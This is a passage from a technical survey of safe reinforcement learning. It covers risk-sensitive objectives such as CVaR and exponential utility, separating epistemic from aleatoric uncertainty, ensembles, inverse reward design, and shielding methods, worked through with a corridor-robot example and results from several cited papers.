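Q̂(s, a) ← min{ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′) }

Under this rule, estimates can only decrease, so they have to start high, and an action the agent has never tried keeps its high starting value. The rule is therefore optimistic wherever the agent has no data, even though it is meant to be extremely cautious. The corridor robot would permanently lower its estimate for A after its first fall and then walk into B or C.

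Where the agent does have data, the rule can be far too pessimistic. Gaskett tested it in 2003 in a grid world with a cliff, where moves sometimes go astray. According to García and Fernández, the agent became so pessimistic that the rule could do more harm than good. A likely reason is that an unlucky run of slips can lead over the cliff from almost anywhere. Every action then has a similar worst case, and the agent has little reason to head for the goal. Gaskett's compromise mixes the best and worst actions in the next state, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

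r + γ [ (1 − w) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) + w min_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

If the best action in the next state is worth 10 and the worst is worth −100, a weight of 0.5 gives that state a value of −45. With this weight, Gaskett's agent was about as pessimistic as Heger's but did sometimes reach the goal.

### Variance and exponential utility

A less extreme objective subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return:

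E[G] − λ Var(G)

A variance penalty also penalizes unexpectedly high returns. Suppose one action always returns 10 and another returns 10 or 20 with equal probability. The second action never returns less than the first, and its return has a mean of 15 and a variance of 25. With λ = 0.5, its score is 15 − 12.5 = 2.5, while the first action scores 10, so the agent chooses the first. García and Fernández add that variance can understate the risk of rare but very severe losses.

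Variance is also hard to optimise. Ordinary reinforcement learning can improve a policy one step at a time because raising the values of all later states never makes an action that leads to them worse. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, point out that this fails for variance. An action can have high variance even if every later state has low variance, because the states it may lead to can have very different expected returns.

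Exponential utility avoids the mistake with the two actions, since it always rates a higher return as better. The agent maximises

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)] ≈ E[G] + (β/2) Var(G)

where the approximation holds for β close to 0. A negative β makes the agent cautious and a positive β makes it seek risk. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use a known result to show what this caution amounts to. For negative β, the objective equals

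min_Q { E_Q[G] + KL(Q, P) / |β| }

Let P be the distribution of episodes under the agent's model. An imaginary opponent replaces P with a worse distribution Q, subject to a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q, P), which measures how far Q is from P. The agent thus prepares for the worst case among distributions close to its own model. Noorani and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The performance of an agent trained to maximize average return dropped significantly, while risk-sensitive training made the policies more robust to such changes.

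### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, considers only the bad end of the distribution. For a fraction α, such as 5%, the value at risk VaR_α is the return that separates the worst α of cases from the rest. CVaR is the average below that point:

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_y(G) dy

For 100 equally likely returns and α = 5%, CVaR is the average of the five lowest. At α = 1 it equals the expected return, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. In the variance example, CVaR at 5% is 10 for both actions because it excludes the returns of 20.

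*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives an equivalent definition of CVaR as the expected return after an opponent has reweighted the outcomes to make that return as low as possible. The opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. With α = 5%, the opponent can raise the probability of a crash from 1% to 20%.

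### Caution under a wrong model

All these objectives measure the spread of returns under the agent's model. That spread is the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the model may be wrong. Suppose the robot has learned from other corridors that floors continue, and its model predicts a solid floor in corridor C. Every simulated crossing ends safely with the same return. The variance is zero, and the worst case, the exponential utility and the CVaR all equal the mean, so C appears riskless under all four objectives.

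A more cautious setting does not help if the model gives a fall zero probability. CVaR lets the opponent multiply a probability by 20 or by 20 million, depending on the setting, but the fall's probability remains zero. With exponential utility, the divergence penalty is infinite for any Q that includes an outcome P excludes, so the opponent can never add the fall.

Agents often learn the distribution of returns without a model of the environment, and the spread they learn can be wrong even in familiar states. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested 33 agents that used three standard methods on small versions of Atari games. Prasad selected states where an agent's predictions implied that its two best actions differed in risk, then played 2,000 continuations of each action from a snapshot of the state. Among the 2% of states with the largest predicted differences,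 the continuations refuted 40% to 95% of the predictions, depending on the game and method. Predicted and actual differences were almost uncorrelated. In some Breakout states, the network predicted a difference in risk even though the ball was already lost and all 2,000 continuations gave the same return.

The test could detect real risk, confirming 143 of 147 predictions in an artificial corridor where the agent chose between a certain reward and a fair gamble. Most of the errors in the Atari games were false alarms, but they could also lead to worse choices. In Seaquest, at the states with the strongest predictions where one action was measurably safer, an agent choosing by the learned CVaR picked that action only 24–34% of the time. In Breakout it picked the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for an agent that ignored risk. Prasad found no way to predict which result to expect.

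### Caution about the model itself

To be cautious about what it does not know, an agent has to consider more than one model. A robust Markov decision process gives it a set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities and asks for the policy with the best expected return under the worst of them:

max_π min_{p ∈ 𝒫} E_{π,p}[G]

For corridor A, a designer might use the range of fall probabilities that holds 95% of the robot's belief under a uniform prior, which runs from about 0.22 to 0.40. In the worst model, the robot falls with probability 0.40. The robot has no data for B and C, so without further assumptions the set of possible fall probabilities runs from 0 to 1, and the worst model makes a fall certain. The robot therefore stays in A. If the designer leaves high probabilities out of the set, the robot has no protection against them.

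The worst model in a set may be very implausible, so another option is to weigh models by how probable they are. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, start from a belief ξ over models μ and compare two places to apply a cautious utility function U:

- aleatoric caution: ∫ E_μ[U(G)] dξ(μ)
- epistemic caution: ∫ U(E_μ[G]) dξ(μ)

With aleatoric caution, the agent applies U to each possible return. With epistemic caution, it first averages the returns within each model, which removes the effect of chance, and then applies U to these averages, which vary only between models.

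Suppose the robot knows from thousands of crossings that it falls half the time in a fourth corridor, D. Under a uniform prior, its expected chance of falling in B is also one half. A fall loses 1 point, and the utility is exponential with β = −5. Converted back into points, both corridors are worth −0.86 under aleatoric caution, because one crossing has the same odds in each. Under epistemic caution, D is worth −0.50, its plain average, and B is worth −0.68, which includes a 0.18 penalty for not knowing how dangerous B is.

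The experiments in this paper give only weak support for the method. In a grid world, cautious and neutral agents behaved almost identically, apart from a small difference in the number of falls. In an option-pricing task, agents with a CVaR objective or a β of −0.001 were overly cautious, while agents with a β of −0.01 or −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary agent. The order of the β results is odd because a more negative β should make an agent more cautious.

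### Both kinds of uncertainty at once

Being cautious only about which model is correct leaves out the risk from randomness within each model. Rigter and colleagues account for both risks by applying CVaR to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The state in this process includes everything the agent has observed so far, which determines its current belief about the environment. When planning, the agent can therefore take into account what it will learn later.

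They prove that CVaR in this setting gives the opponent one budget to divide. The opponent can make a bad model more likely by a factor δ and can make bad transitions within a model more likely by factors ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, as long as

δ · ξ₁ · ξ₂ · … · ξ_H ≤ 1/α

for every model and every sequence of H steps. With α = 5%, the budget is 20. The opponent could make a pessimistic model four times as likely and an unlucky sequence under that model five times as likely.

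Their betting game shows why the agent has to keep its uncertainty about the model. A player starts with 10 units of money and makes six bets of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units. The chance of winning is unknown but the same for every bet, with a Beta(10/11, 1/11) prior, so the player expects to lose one bet in eleven. If the player plans as though this average were the true chance, six losses in a row have a probability of (1/11)⁶, about one in 1.8 million. Under the actual prior, the probability is 1.9%, because a first loss is evidence that the chance of winning is low, which makes further losses likely. An agent concerned with the worst 3% of outcomes therefore has to account for six straight losses.

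Rigter and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes of this game and of a driving task with unknown traffic. The table gives the average return over the worst 3% of episodes and over all episodes. Both CVaR planners used α = 3%.

| Planner | Betting, worst 3% | Betting, all | Driving, worst 3% | Driving, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR with the full belief | 9.98 | 10.00 | 23.51 | 29.56 |
| CVaR with the averaged model | 0.00 | 15.72 | 20.65 | 30.13 |
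| Expected return with the full belief | 0.00 | 59.36 | 5.56 | 50.16 |

The planner that used the averaged model lost everything in the worst 3% of betting episodes, although it had the same objective as the planner that used the full belief. The safe result meant giving up an average return of 59, because a player who ends with 10 units has hardly bet at all. The true model in each episode was drawn from the agent's prior, so the prior was correct by construction. The method needs a long search even for these small problems, and Rigter and colleagues list its limited scalability as a weakness.

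### The corridors at the worst 5%

For the robot, it matters a great deal whether CVaR averages over the worst 5% of outcomes or the worst 5% of beliefs. Under a uniform prior, the expected chance of falling on a single crossing is well above 5% in every corridor. The worst 5% of outcomes are therefore all falls, and CVaR over outcomes rates the three corridors equally.

The average over the worst 5% of beliefs about the chance of falling does separate A from B and C. For B and C, the worst 5% under a uniform prior runs from 0.95 to 1 and averages 0.975. For A, the 100 crossings have narrowed the belief to a Beta(31, 71) distribution, whose worst 5% averages about 0.40.

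When the robot makes repeated crossings, its belief does affect the distribution of outcomes. Suppose it has to cross the same corridor 100 more times, and a person sets it upright after each fall. Under the uniform prior, every number of falls in B from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the worst 5% of outcomes average 98 falls. A robot that replaces its belief with the average chance of 0.5 treats the crossings as 100 separate coin tosses and calculates an average of only about 60 falls in the worst 5%.

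| Average over the worst 5% | Corridor A | Corridor B or C |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of one crossing, uniform prior | A fall | A fall |
| Chance of falling, uniform prior | 0.40 | 0.975 |
| Chance of falling, Beta(1, 19) prior | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Falls in 100 crossings, full belief, uniform prior | 44 | 98 |
| Falls in 100 crossings, average chance, uniform prior | 40 | 60 |

The optimistic Beta(1, 19) prior reverses the ranking, and stricter caution barely helps. Even for the worst 0.1% of beliefs, the averages are about 0.40 for A and 0.34 for B and C, so the robot would still try an unknown corridor. This happens because CVaR is computed from the belief, which is just the prior for a corridor without data.

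### Ensembles and their agreement

With a table of counts, an agent can keep a Beta distribution for each corridor, but a neural network has no equally simple way to track epistemic uncertainty. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different starting weights or different samples of the data. Their predictions should be similar where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so the spread of the predictions serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

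If each network predicts a whole distribution of returns, the ensemble can also separate this from chance. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a common way to do so. Write θ_τ for the return that a network predicts at quantile τ, for example at the 10% or 90% point of the distribution. Then

epistemic = average over τ of the variance of θ_τ between networks

aleatoric = variance over τ of the average θ_τ of the networks

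In the simplest case, two networks each predict two equally likely returns:

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 0 or 10 | 25 | 0 |
| 0 or 0 | 10 or 10 | 0 | 25 |
| 10 or 10 | 10 or 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row both measures are zero, even if the true return is −1,000.

An early robot that relied on an ensemble had to learn about collisions by having some. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, wanted those collisions to happen at low speed. They trained several networks on resampled versions of the data, a technique called bootstrapping, and also switched off random units in each network to get more variation. Each network gives a score f for a planned manoeuvre, and the robot estimates the probability of a collision as

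L( mean(f) + λ · sd(f) ), with L(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

Suppose the mean score is −3, which alone corresponds to a collision probability of 5%. If the standard deviation across the networks is 2 and λ is 1, the estimate rises to 27%. The penalty for a collision grows with the square of the speed, so the robot slows down where its networks' predictions differ.

In two runs with a small radio-controlled car, this method led to 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than the same method without the uncertainty term, with comparable driving performance. Tests on a simulated drone gave better evidence that the disagreement between networks was informative. When Kahn and colleagues replaced it with a constant, small constants did not make training safer, and a constant large enough to do so made the drone much worse at its task. They also warned that a robot can usually run only a few networks,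 so the uncertainty estimate is often inaccurate, and that an overly optimistic estimate may lead to catastrophic failures. The real drone and car each used five networks, while the simulated drone used 50.

Adding more networks does not make up for missing data. Suppose the robot has crossed a fifth corridor 20 times without falling. Every resample of these data also contains 20 safe crossings, so simple bootstrapped estimates all put the chance of falling at exactly 0. With a uniform prior, the worst 5% of beliefs still average a 0.17 chance of falling. Neural networks do more than count falls, so their different starting weights may make them disagree about an unfamiliar corridor. But if they have all learned from pictures in which floors continue, they may all predict a floor in corridor C.

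Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence of safety, and some methods depend on it heavily. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it as a failure when the agent leaves the region where the ensemble is sufficiently certain, which keeps the agent out of places where the networks disagree. If the networks are all wrong about a state in the same way, however, that state stays inside the permitted region. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an ensemble's value estimates to build a set of plausible values for all the actions in a state, then evaluates policies robustly over that set, so its result also depends on how far the estimates differ. When Prasad also tried an ensemble of five on the three Atari games, the share of refuted predictions fell from 95%, 100% and 95% to 81%, 98% and 57%, but the correlation with real risk stayed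 close to zero.

### Tests that separate ignorance from chance

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tested whether caution about the model adds anything to caution about outcomes. In its driving task, a short route crosses three hazardous cells and a longer detour is safe. The short route has the lower expected cost, although it ends in a crash in about 27% of drives. The agents have plenty of data on the other cells but have observed each hazardous cell only k times. The experiment compared three agents:

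- One minimises the expected cost under its single best estimate of the crash probabilities. It always takes the short route.
- One applies CVaR to the same best estimate. It takes the short route while k is small and switches to the detour once it has enough data.
- One applies CVaR to a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the data. It takes the detour at every k.

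If the three cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10% of the time. There is a 59% chance that five observations of such a cell include no crash, and the best estimate of the crash probability is then zero. An agent that applies CVaR to this estimate finds no bad outcomes. The CVaR agents had the same objective, so the difference between them comes from the credal set. This is direct evidence that a risk-averse objective needs a separate way to account for ignorance, although the task was small and a safe alternative was always available.

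*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel et al., 2026) lets a simulated car request advice when either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty is high. Each member of an ensemble predicts the distribution of returns for each action. One version of the epistemic measure is the variance between the members' CVaR estimates for an action, averaged over all actions. The aleatoric measure averages the members' predicted distributions for the action the car intends to take and computes the variance within the lower tail. The car can therefore still request advice at an intersection with a blocked view after many visits, because more visits do not reveal what is behind the obstruction.

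At intersections without traffic lights, the method raised the success rate by 5–7% compared with the same type of learner without advice. This gain reflects the whole method, including rules for how long advice lasts and how soon the car may ask again, so the separation's contribution is unclear. The aleatoric measure also misses predictable crashes. If an action leads to the same crash every time and the ensemble has learned this, both uncertainties are zero. The car then depends on its CVaR objective to choose a different action, and gets no advice if all its actions are equally bad.

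### Caution that prevents learning

An agent that is cautious about what it doesn't know avoids the experience that would reduce its uncertainty, as the robot does when it stays in corridor A. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also concluded that risk-averse policies explore less.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem in a grid world, where a risk-averse method settled on a policy that never found the correct solution. In the paper's remedy, the agent explores by assuming that the reward of an uncertain action is near the top of its plausible range and the cost near the bottom. This led to better policies, but the method aims for safety after training and does not guarantee it during exploration. In corridor C, assuming a low cost would send the robot over the drop.

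A quantile of the belief can express either attitude. With a uniform prior, a robot that uses the 95% quantile of its belief rates the chance of falling at 0.38 in A and 0.95 in B, so it stays in A. If it uses the 20% quantile, the figures are 0.27 and 0.20, so it tries B. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) uses a quantile objective to make an agent robust early in learning and exploratory later, when it needs to find the best policy. That order makes sense if the agent's early experience teaches it something about the states it has so far avoided. The robot learns nothing about B or C by crossing A, so waiting would not make its first visit to either any safer.

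### When the agent does not know what counts as harm

So far, the agent has known its objective but been unsure what its actions would lead to. An agent may also predict an outcome correctly without knowing how bad it is, like the cleaning robot that tries to wash a pet. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) applies risk-averse planning to this kind of uncertainty. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt and writes a reward function for those. The robot later comes across lava, to which the reward function assigns an arbitrary value.

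Their method treats the designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, gathered in the training environment. The features φ of a route might list how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and the reward is a weighted sum w·φ. If w* stands for the true weights and w̃ for those the designer wrote down, the method assumes

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp( κ w*·φ̃ )

Here φ̃ is the average of the features on the routes that w̃ produces in training, and κ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The designer probably picked weights that led to good behaviour in training. Training contained no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the true weight for lava has no effect on the product. The designer was equally likely to write this reward function whether they hated lava or loved it, so the robot's belief about lava stays as wide as its prior, while its beliefs about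 grass and dirt become narrower.

The robot then draws samples of w from this belief and plans using the worst sample for each square. Suppose three samples give lava a weight of −9, 0 and +9. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises the expected reward treats lava as neutral and may drive through it. A robot that plans for the worst uses −9 and drives around the lava.

Planning for the worst case requires a reference point because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. If the designer assigns zero to one action's features, that action's reward looks certain, and the robot will choose it unless the alternative is better under every sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, including the starting state, and got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the average features seen in training. With this reference point, the robot falls back on behaviour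 similar to what its designer saw.

In simple grid worlds, the robots avoided the lava. The method also worked when they had no lava sensor and relied on 50 raw measurements per square, but it did less well when a classifier first sorted every square into the known terrains. A classifier with no category for lava sometimes labels it as a target, which removes the evidence that the terrain is new. The method also assumes that some combination of weights in its prior represents the true reward reasonably well.

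Even when a risk-sensitive objective works as intended, the robot avoids good surprises along with bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava, because nothing in training showed what either is worth. They expect that the robot will have to ask its designer follow-up questions.

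## Shields in states the agent does not know

An agent with a risk-sensitive objective can still choose any action, so its safety depends on how well it has learned to be cautious. A shield is a separate component that blocks or replaces the agent's actions when a model of the environment shows they are not safe enough. A shield can protect even an agent that has learned nothing yet. But someone has to supply the model or learn it from data, and the model may not cover the state the agent is in.

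### Keeping a rule whatever the environment does

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The designer supplies a safety rule and an abstraction. The rule is a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. The abstraction is a coarse, finite model, without probabilities, of what may follow each action. It must allow for everything the real environment can do, but it can omit anything irrelevant to the rule.

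One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear on the inflow valve, each setting must last at least three seconds. In the abstraction of the tank, 1 to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and 0 to 1 flow out. The abstraction omits how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn.

A program turns the rule and the abstraction into a game in which the environment may make any move the abstraction permits. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to solve this game. The program lists the states that break the rule, then adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into a listed state on the next move. It repeats this until the list stops growing. The states left over form the winning region, from which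 the agent can keep the rule forever. The listed states are supercritical in the terms of Hans and colleagues, like the state of the gas turbine that could no longer avoid a fatal transition.

The shield allows an action only if the action is certain to lead to another state in the winning region. In the tank example, it keeps the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres if the valve were closed for three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction would make a violation possible after that action.

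A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it with a safe one if necessary. The second method works with any learner, even one whose policy no longer changes. Such a learner may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### Accepting a small risk

If a gust of wind could always cause a crash, the winning region is empty and the shield has no action to allow. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare probabilities. Let v(a) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within the next few steps after action a, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows a if

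δ · v(a) ≤ min_b v(b)

With δ = 1, the agent may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it may take any. With δ = 0.5, it may take any action with at most twice the lowest available risk. The shield then allows risks up to 0.02 if the safest action has a risk of 0.01, and up to 0.8 if the safest has a risk of 0.4. If a risk-free action exists, it allows only risk-free ones. The rule always leaves at least one action available, but it sets no absolute limit on the risk.

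Jansen and colleagues tested this on Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They learned how the ghosts behave by watching them in small mazes, then computed the shield ten steps ahead. The table shows how often the agent won during 300 training episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
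| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep the agent from being surrounded, although its scores still improved. The simple learner used three features of the game, so the unshielded results are a weak baseline.

Later probabilistic shields often use a fixed limit. Könighofer and colleagues count an action as safe if the agent can still keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps at or below ε. In their simulation of a delivery drone in wind, they tried limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with either positive limit than with no shield or with a limit of 0, which made it take the long way around a building.

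A fixed limit of this kind can fail when the agent takes small risks repeatedly. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a limit of 0.1 over four steps, where one action is harmless and another causes a violation 10% of the time. The shield allows the risky action at the first step because the agent could choose the harmless one afterwards. The same reasoning applies at each later step. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a 34% chance of a violation, although the shield allowed every step.

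*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which assumes a known model, closes this gap by having the agent assign a safety level to each possible next state. These levels work like a budget. Suppose the agent starts with a budget of 0.1 and takes the risky action. A violation uses up a budget of 1, so the budget x for the remaining steps has to satisfy

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x ≤ 0.1

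The only solution is x = 0, which leaves the agent only the harmless action for the rest of the episode. Könighofer and colleagues consider this way of counting risk hard to compute. They also consider it conservative, because the agent loses options over past risks that caused no harm.

### When the state is not in the model

A shield's guarantee holds only if the model covers every state the agent can reach and everything that can happen there. If the model lists a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A robot whose camera mistakes a drop for a floor would look up the wrong state, even if the model is accurate.

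In the original construction, Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won by the agent if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. Every later state then counts as won too, so the shield permits any action. This makes sense for the proof, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. But if a faulty valve let 3 litres per second into the tank, the shield would stop protecting the tank as soon as the readings contradicted the abstraction. The shields of Jansen and colleagues also permit any action in states for which nobody has computed a shield. In their warehouse simulation, where forklifts could collide in narrow corridors, they covered only the crossings nearest the exit. The agent completed its deliveries in 16% of episodes with no crossings covered, 31% with two and 71% with eight. Covering more crossings had little further effect,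 so leaving states out was reasonable there, but the designers knew where the danger was.

Before the agent enters an unknown state, the shield can block every action that might lead there, which would keep the corridor robot out of both B and C. Once the agent is inside, the shield can't block every action, because standing still is also an action.

For states outside the winning region, Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a preset action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. Finding the safest action requires the model, so this option fails in states the model doesn't include. A preset action or a backup policy can still work there, which is why PI-SRL hands control to a backup policy in unknown states. But the designer has to know that the fallback suits states nobody has described. Braking stops a delivery robot almost anywhere, but cutting a helicopter's engine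 does not make it safe.

Of the three defaults, allowing everything is the hardest to defend on safety grounds, because it removes the protection just when the model has proved wrong. A shield can both block at the border and hand over beyond it.

### From a best guess to an interval

A designer who does not know the transition probabilities can estimate them from data. The simplest estimate is the observed frequency, but a shield built on it has no guarantee, because a risky action that happens to go well a few times appears to have no risk.

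An interval model keeps a range for each transition probability, and a robust shield uses the worst values in these ranges. Robust Markov decision processes apply the same worst-case approach to the objective. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds robust shields from a fixed set of recorded data. If the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic shield, which uses the lower end of the range, allows it.

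The estimation method determines how a shield treats an action the agent has never tried. In the table, an action is assumed to have two possible outcomes, failure or no harm, and the bounds are assumed to hold with 95% confidence. The smoothed frequency adds nine imaginary trials with each outcome.

| Estimate of the chance of failure | Never tried | After 29 harmless trials | Harmless trials needed to reach 0.1 |
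|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | None | 0 | 1 |
| Smoothed frequency | 0.50 | 0.19 | 72 |
| Exact upper bound, one-sided | 1 | 0.098 | 29 |
| Exact upper bound, two-sided | 1 | 0.12 | 36 |
| Hoeffding upper bound, two-sided | 1 | 0.25 | 185 |

The one-sided exact bound asks how likely a run of harmless trials would be if the action's risk were 0.1. The probability of n such trials is 0.9ⁿ, which has to be at most 0.05:

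n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

The agent therefore needs 29 trials. A two-sided interval reserves half of the permitted 5% error for its lower end, which raises the number to 36. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler to use but less precise. It puts the true probability within

η = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) )

of the observed frequency, and η falls to 0.1 only after 185 trials.

### The trials a shield forbids

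A strict robust shield with a limit of 0.1 would never permit those trials. Before the first trial, the upper bound on the risk is 1, so the shield blocks the action. The bound can fall only if the agent tries the action, which the shield prevents.

The robot must still choose a corridor. Corridor A has the lowest upper bound on risk, 0.40 by the two-sided exact method, so no corridor meets the shield's 10% limit. A fallback that picks the lowest upper bound would send the robot through A again, where it falls 30% of the time.

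The robot may also have accidents during the trials. If an action's true risk is 0.1, 29 trials cause about three accidents on average. Even an action with a risk of only 0.02, well within the limit, has a 44% chance of failing at least once in 29 trials. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 46 trials. Stricter limits require many more. The one-sided exact bound requires 299 harmless trials for a limit of 0.01 and 2,995 for a limit of 0.001. Where failures are serious enough to justify such limits, few people would want to run the trials on the real machine.

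### Robust shielding with a simulator

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the deadlock by using a simulator, where accidents do no damage. Before training, they sample every action in every state of the safety model. They build exact two-sided intervals from these samples and compute the shield from the intervals. An action without samples would get the interval from 0 to 1 for every transition, so the shield would treat it as the worst case.

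The shield also gives the agent a risk budget. After each action, the expected budget for the next state must not exceed the current budget, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. The agent therefore cannot exceed the limit through a series of small risks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy the shield permits keeps the total probability of a violation within the limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities. They also prove the converse for the learned model, that the shield permits every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the intervals.

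All the intervals have to be right at once, which takes more data. With 1,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have only a 0.00005 probability of being wrong. The number of harmless trials needed to bring an upper bound down to 0.1 then rises from 36 to 101.

Data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible, since it might just be very rare. The method therefore needs as input either the possible transitions or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. If that minimum is 0.1, 36 trials with the same outcome rule out any other outcome at 95% confidence, but if it is 0.001, this takes 3,688 trials. A floor that gives way once in 10,000 crossings would violate even the 0.001 minimum, and the shield could miss the danger.

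The experiments compared the robust shield with one based on observed frequencies and one based on the true probabilities. They used two versions each of Pac-Man, a media-streaming task and a grid world with bombs, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action and state. With small and moderate samples, the frequency-based shield often missed the required level of safety, though its agents earned high rewards. The robust shield met the required level whenever it could be built. In one version of Pac-Man, it could not be built from small samples because the intervals were so wide that no policy met that level. With somewhat more data, the agents using the robust shield were safer than necessary and earned lower rewards. With the largest samples, their results were close to those with the true probabilities.

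These tests are weaker evidence of safety than the proof. Each evaluation covered 15 episodes, and a policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a failure. The method's main limitation is that its simulator must reproduce the real transition probabilities in every state that matters for safety.

### Learning the shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start each episode from the same state instead of using a simulator that they can set to any state. Their agent counts the transitions it observes. Every 1,000 episodes, the program recomputes the intervals and builds a new shield from them. By default, the shield allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still keep the risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action qualifies,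 the shield allows every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

Under this fallback, even a very pessimistic shield can block very little at the start, when the agent knows equally little about everything. With no data, almost every action has a worst-case risk close to 1, so many actions have nearly the same worst-case risk as the safest one, and the shield allows them all. In most of the experiments, the robust shield relied mainly on the fallback for the first 1,000 episodes.

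The deadlock can begin once the agent has data on some actions. Brorholt and colleagues observed that the shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one with too little data. To fix this, they ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick at random from all available actions. When they restricted these random steps to actions the shield allowed, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the five test environments.

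The corridor robot would pick each corridor at random on one in 60 visits to the junction, so collecting 29 trials of corridor B would take about 1,740 visits. Because the random choice does not depend on what the robot has learned, it would also enter corridor C about 29 times in that period and fall every time. As future work, Brorholt and colleagues suggest favouring actions with little data. That would prevent most of the repeated falls but not the first.

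The method also requires a list of possible transitions. In the example of the three corridors, a correct list would show that B leads only to a safe exit and C only to a fall, so the robot would have nothing left to learn about either. The method is designed for agents that know what can happen and need to learn how often. If the list gave both outcomes for both corridors, the deadlock would return.

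Brorholt and colleagues ran each of 21 configurations 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities. The advantage over an unshielded agent was largest in two environments. In gravity, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it, and the unshielded agent's final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With the adaptive shield the figure was about 4%, although the reward was also much lower, at 8.27 instead of 30.35. In crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. The results in both depended strongly on how many steps the shield looked ahead:

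| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

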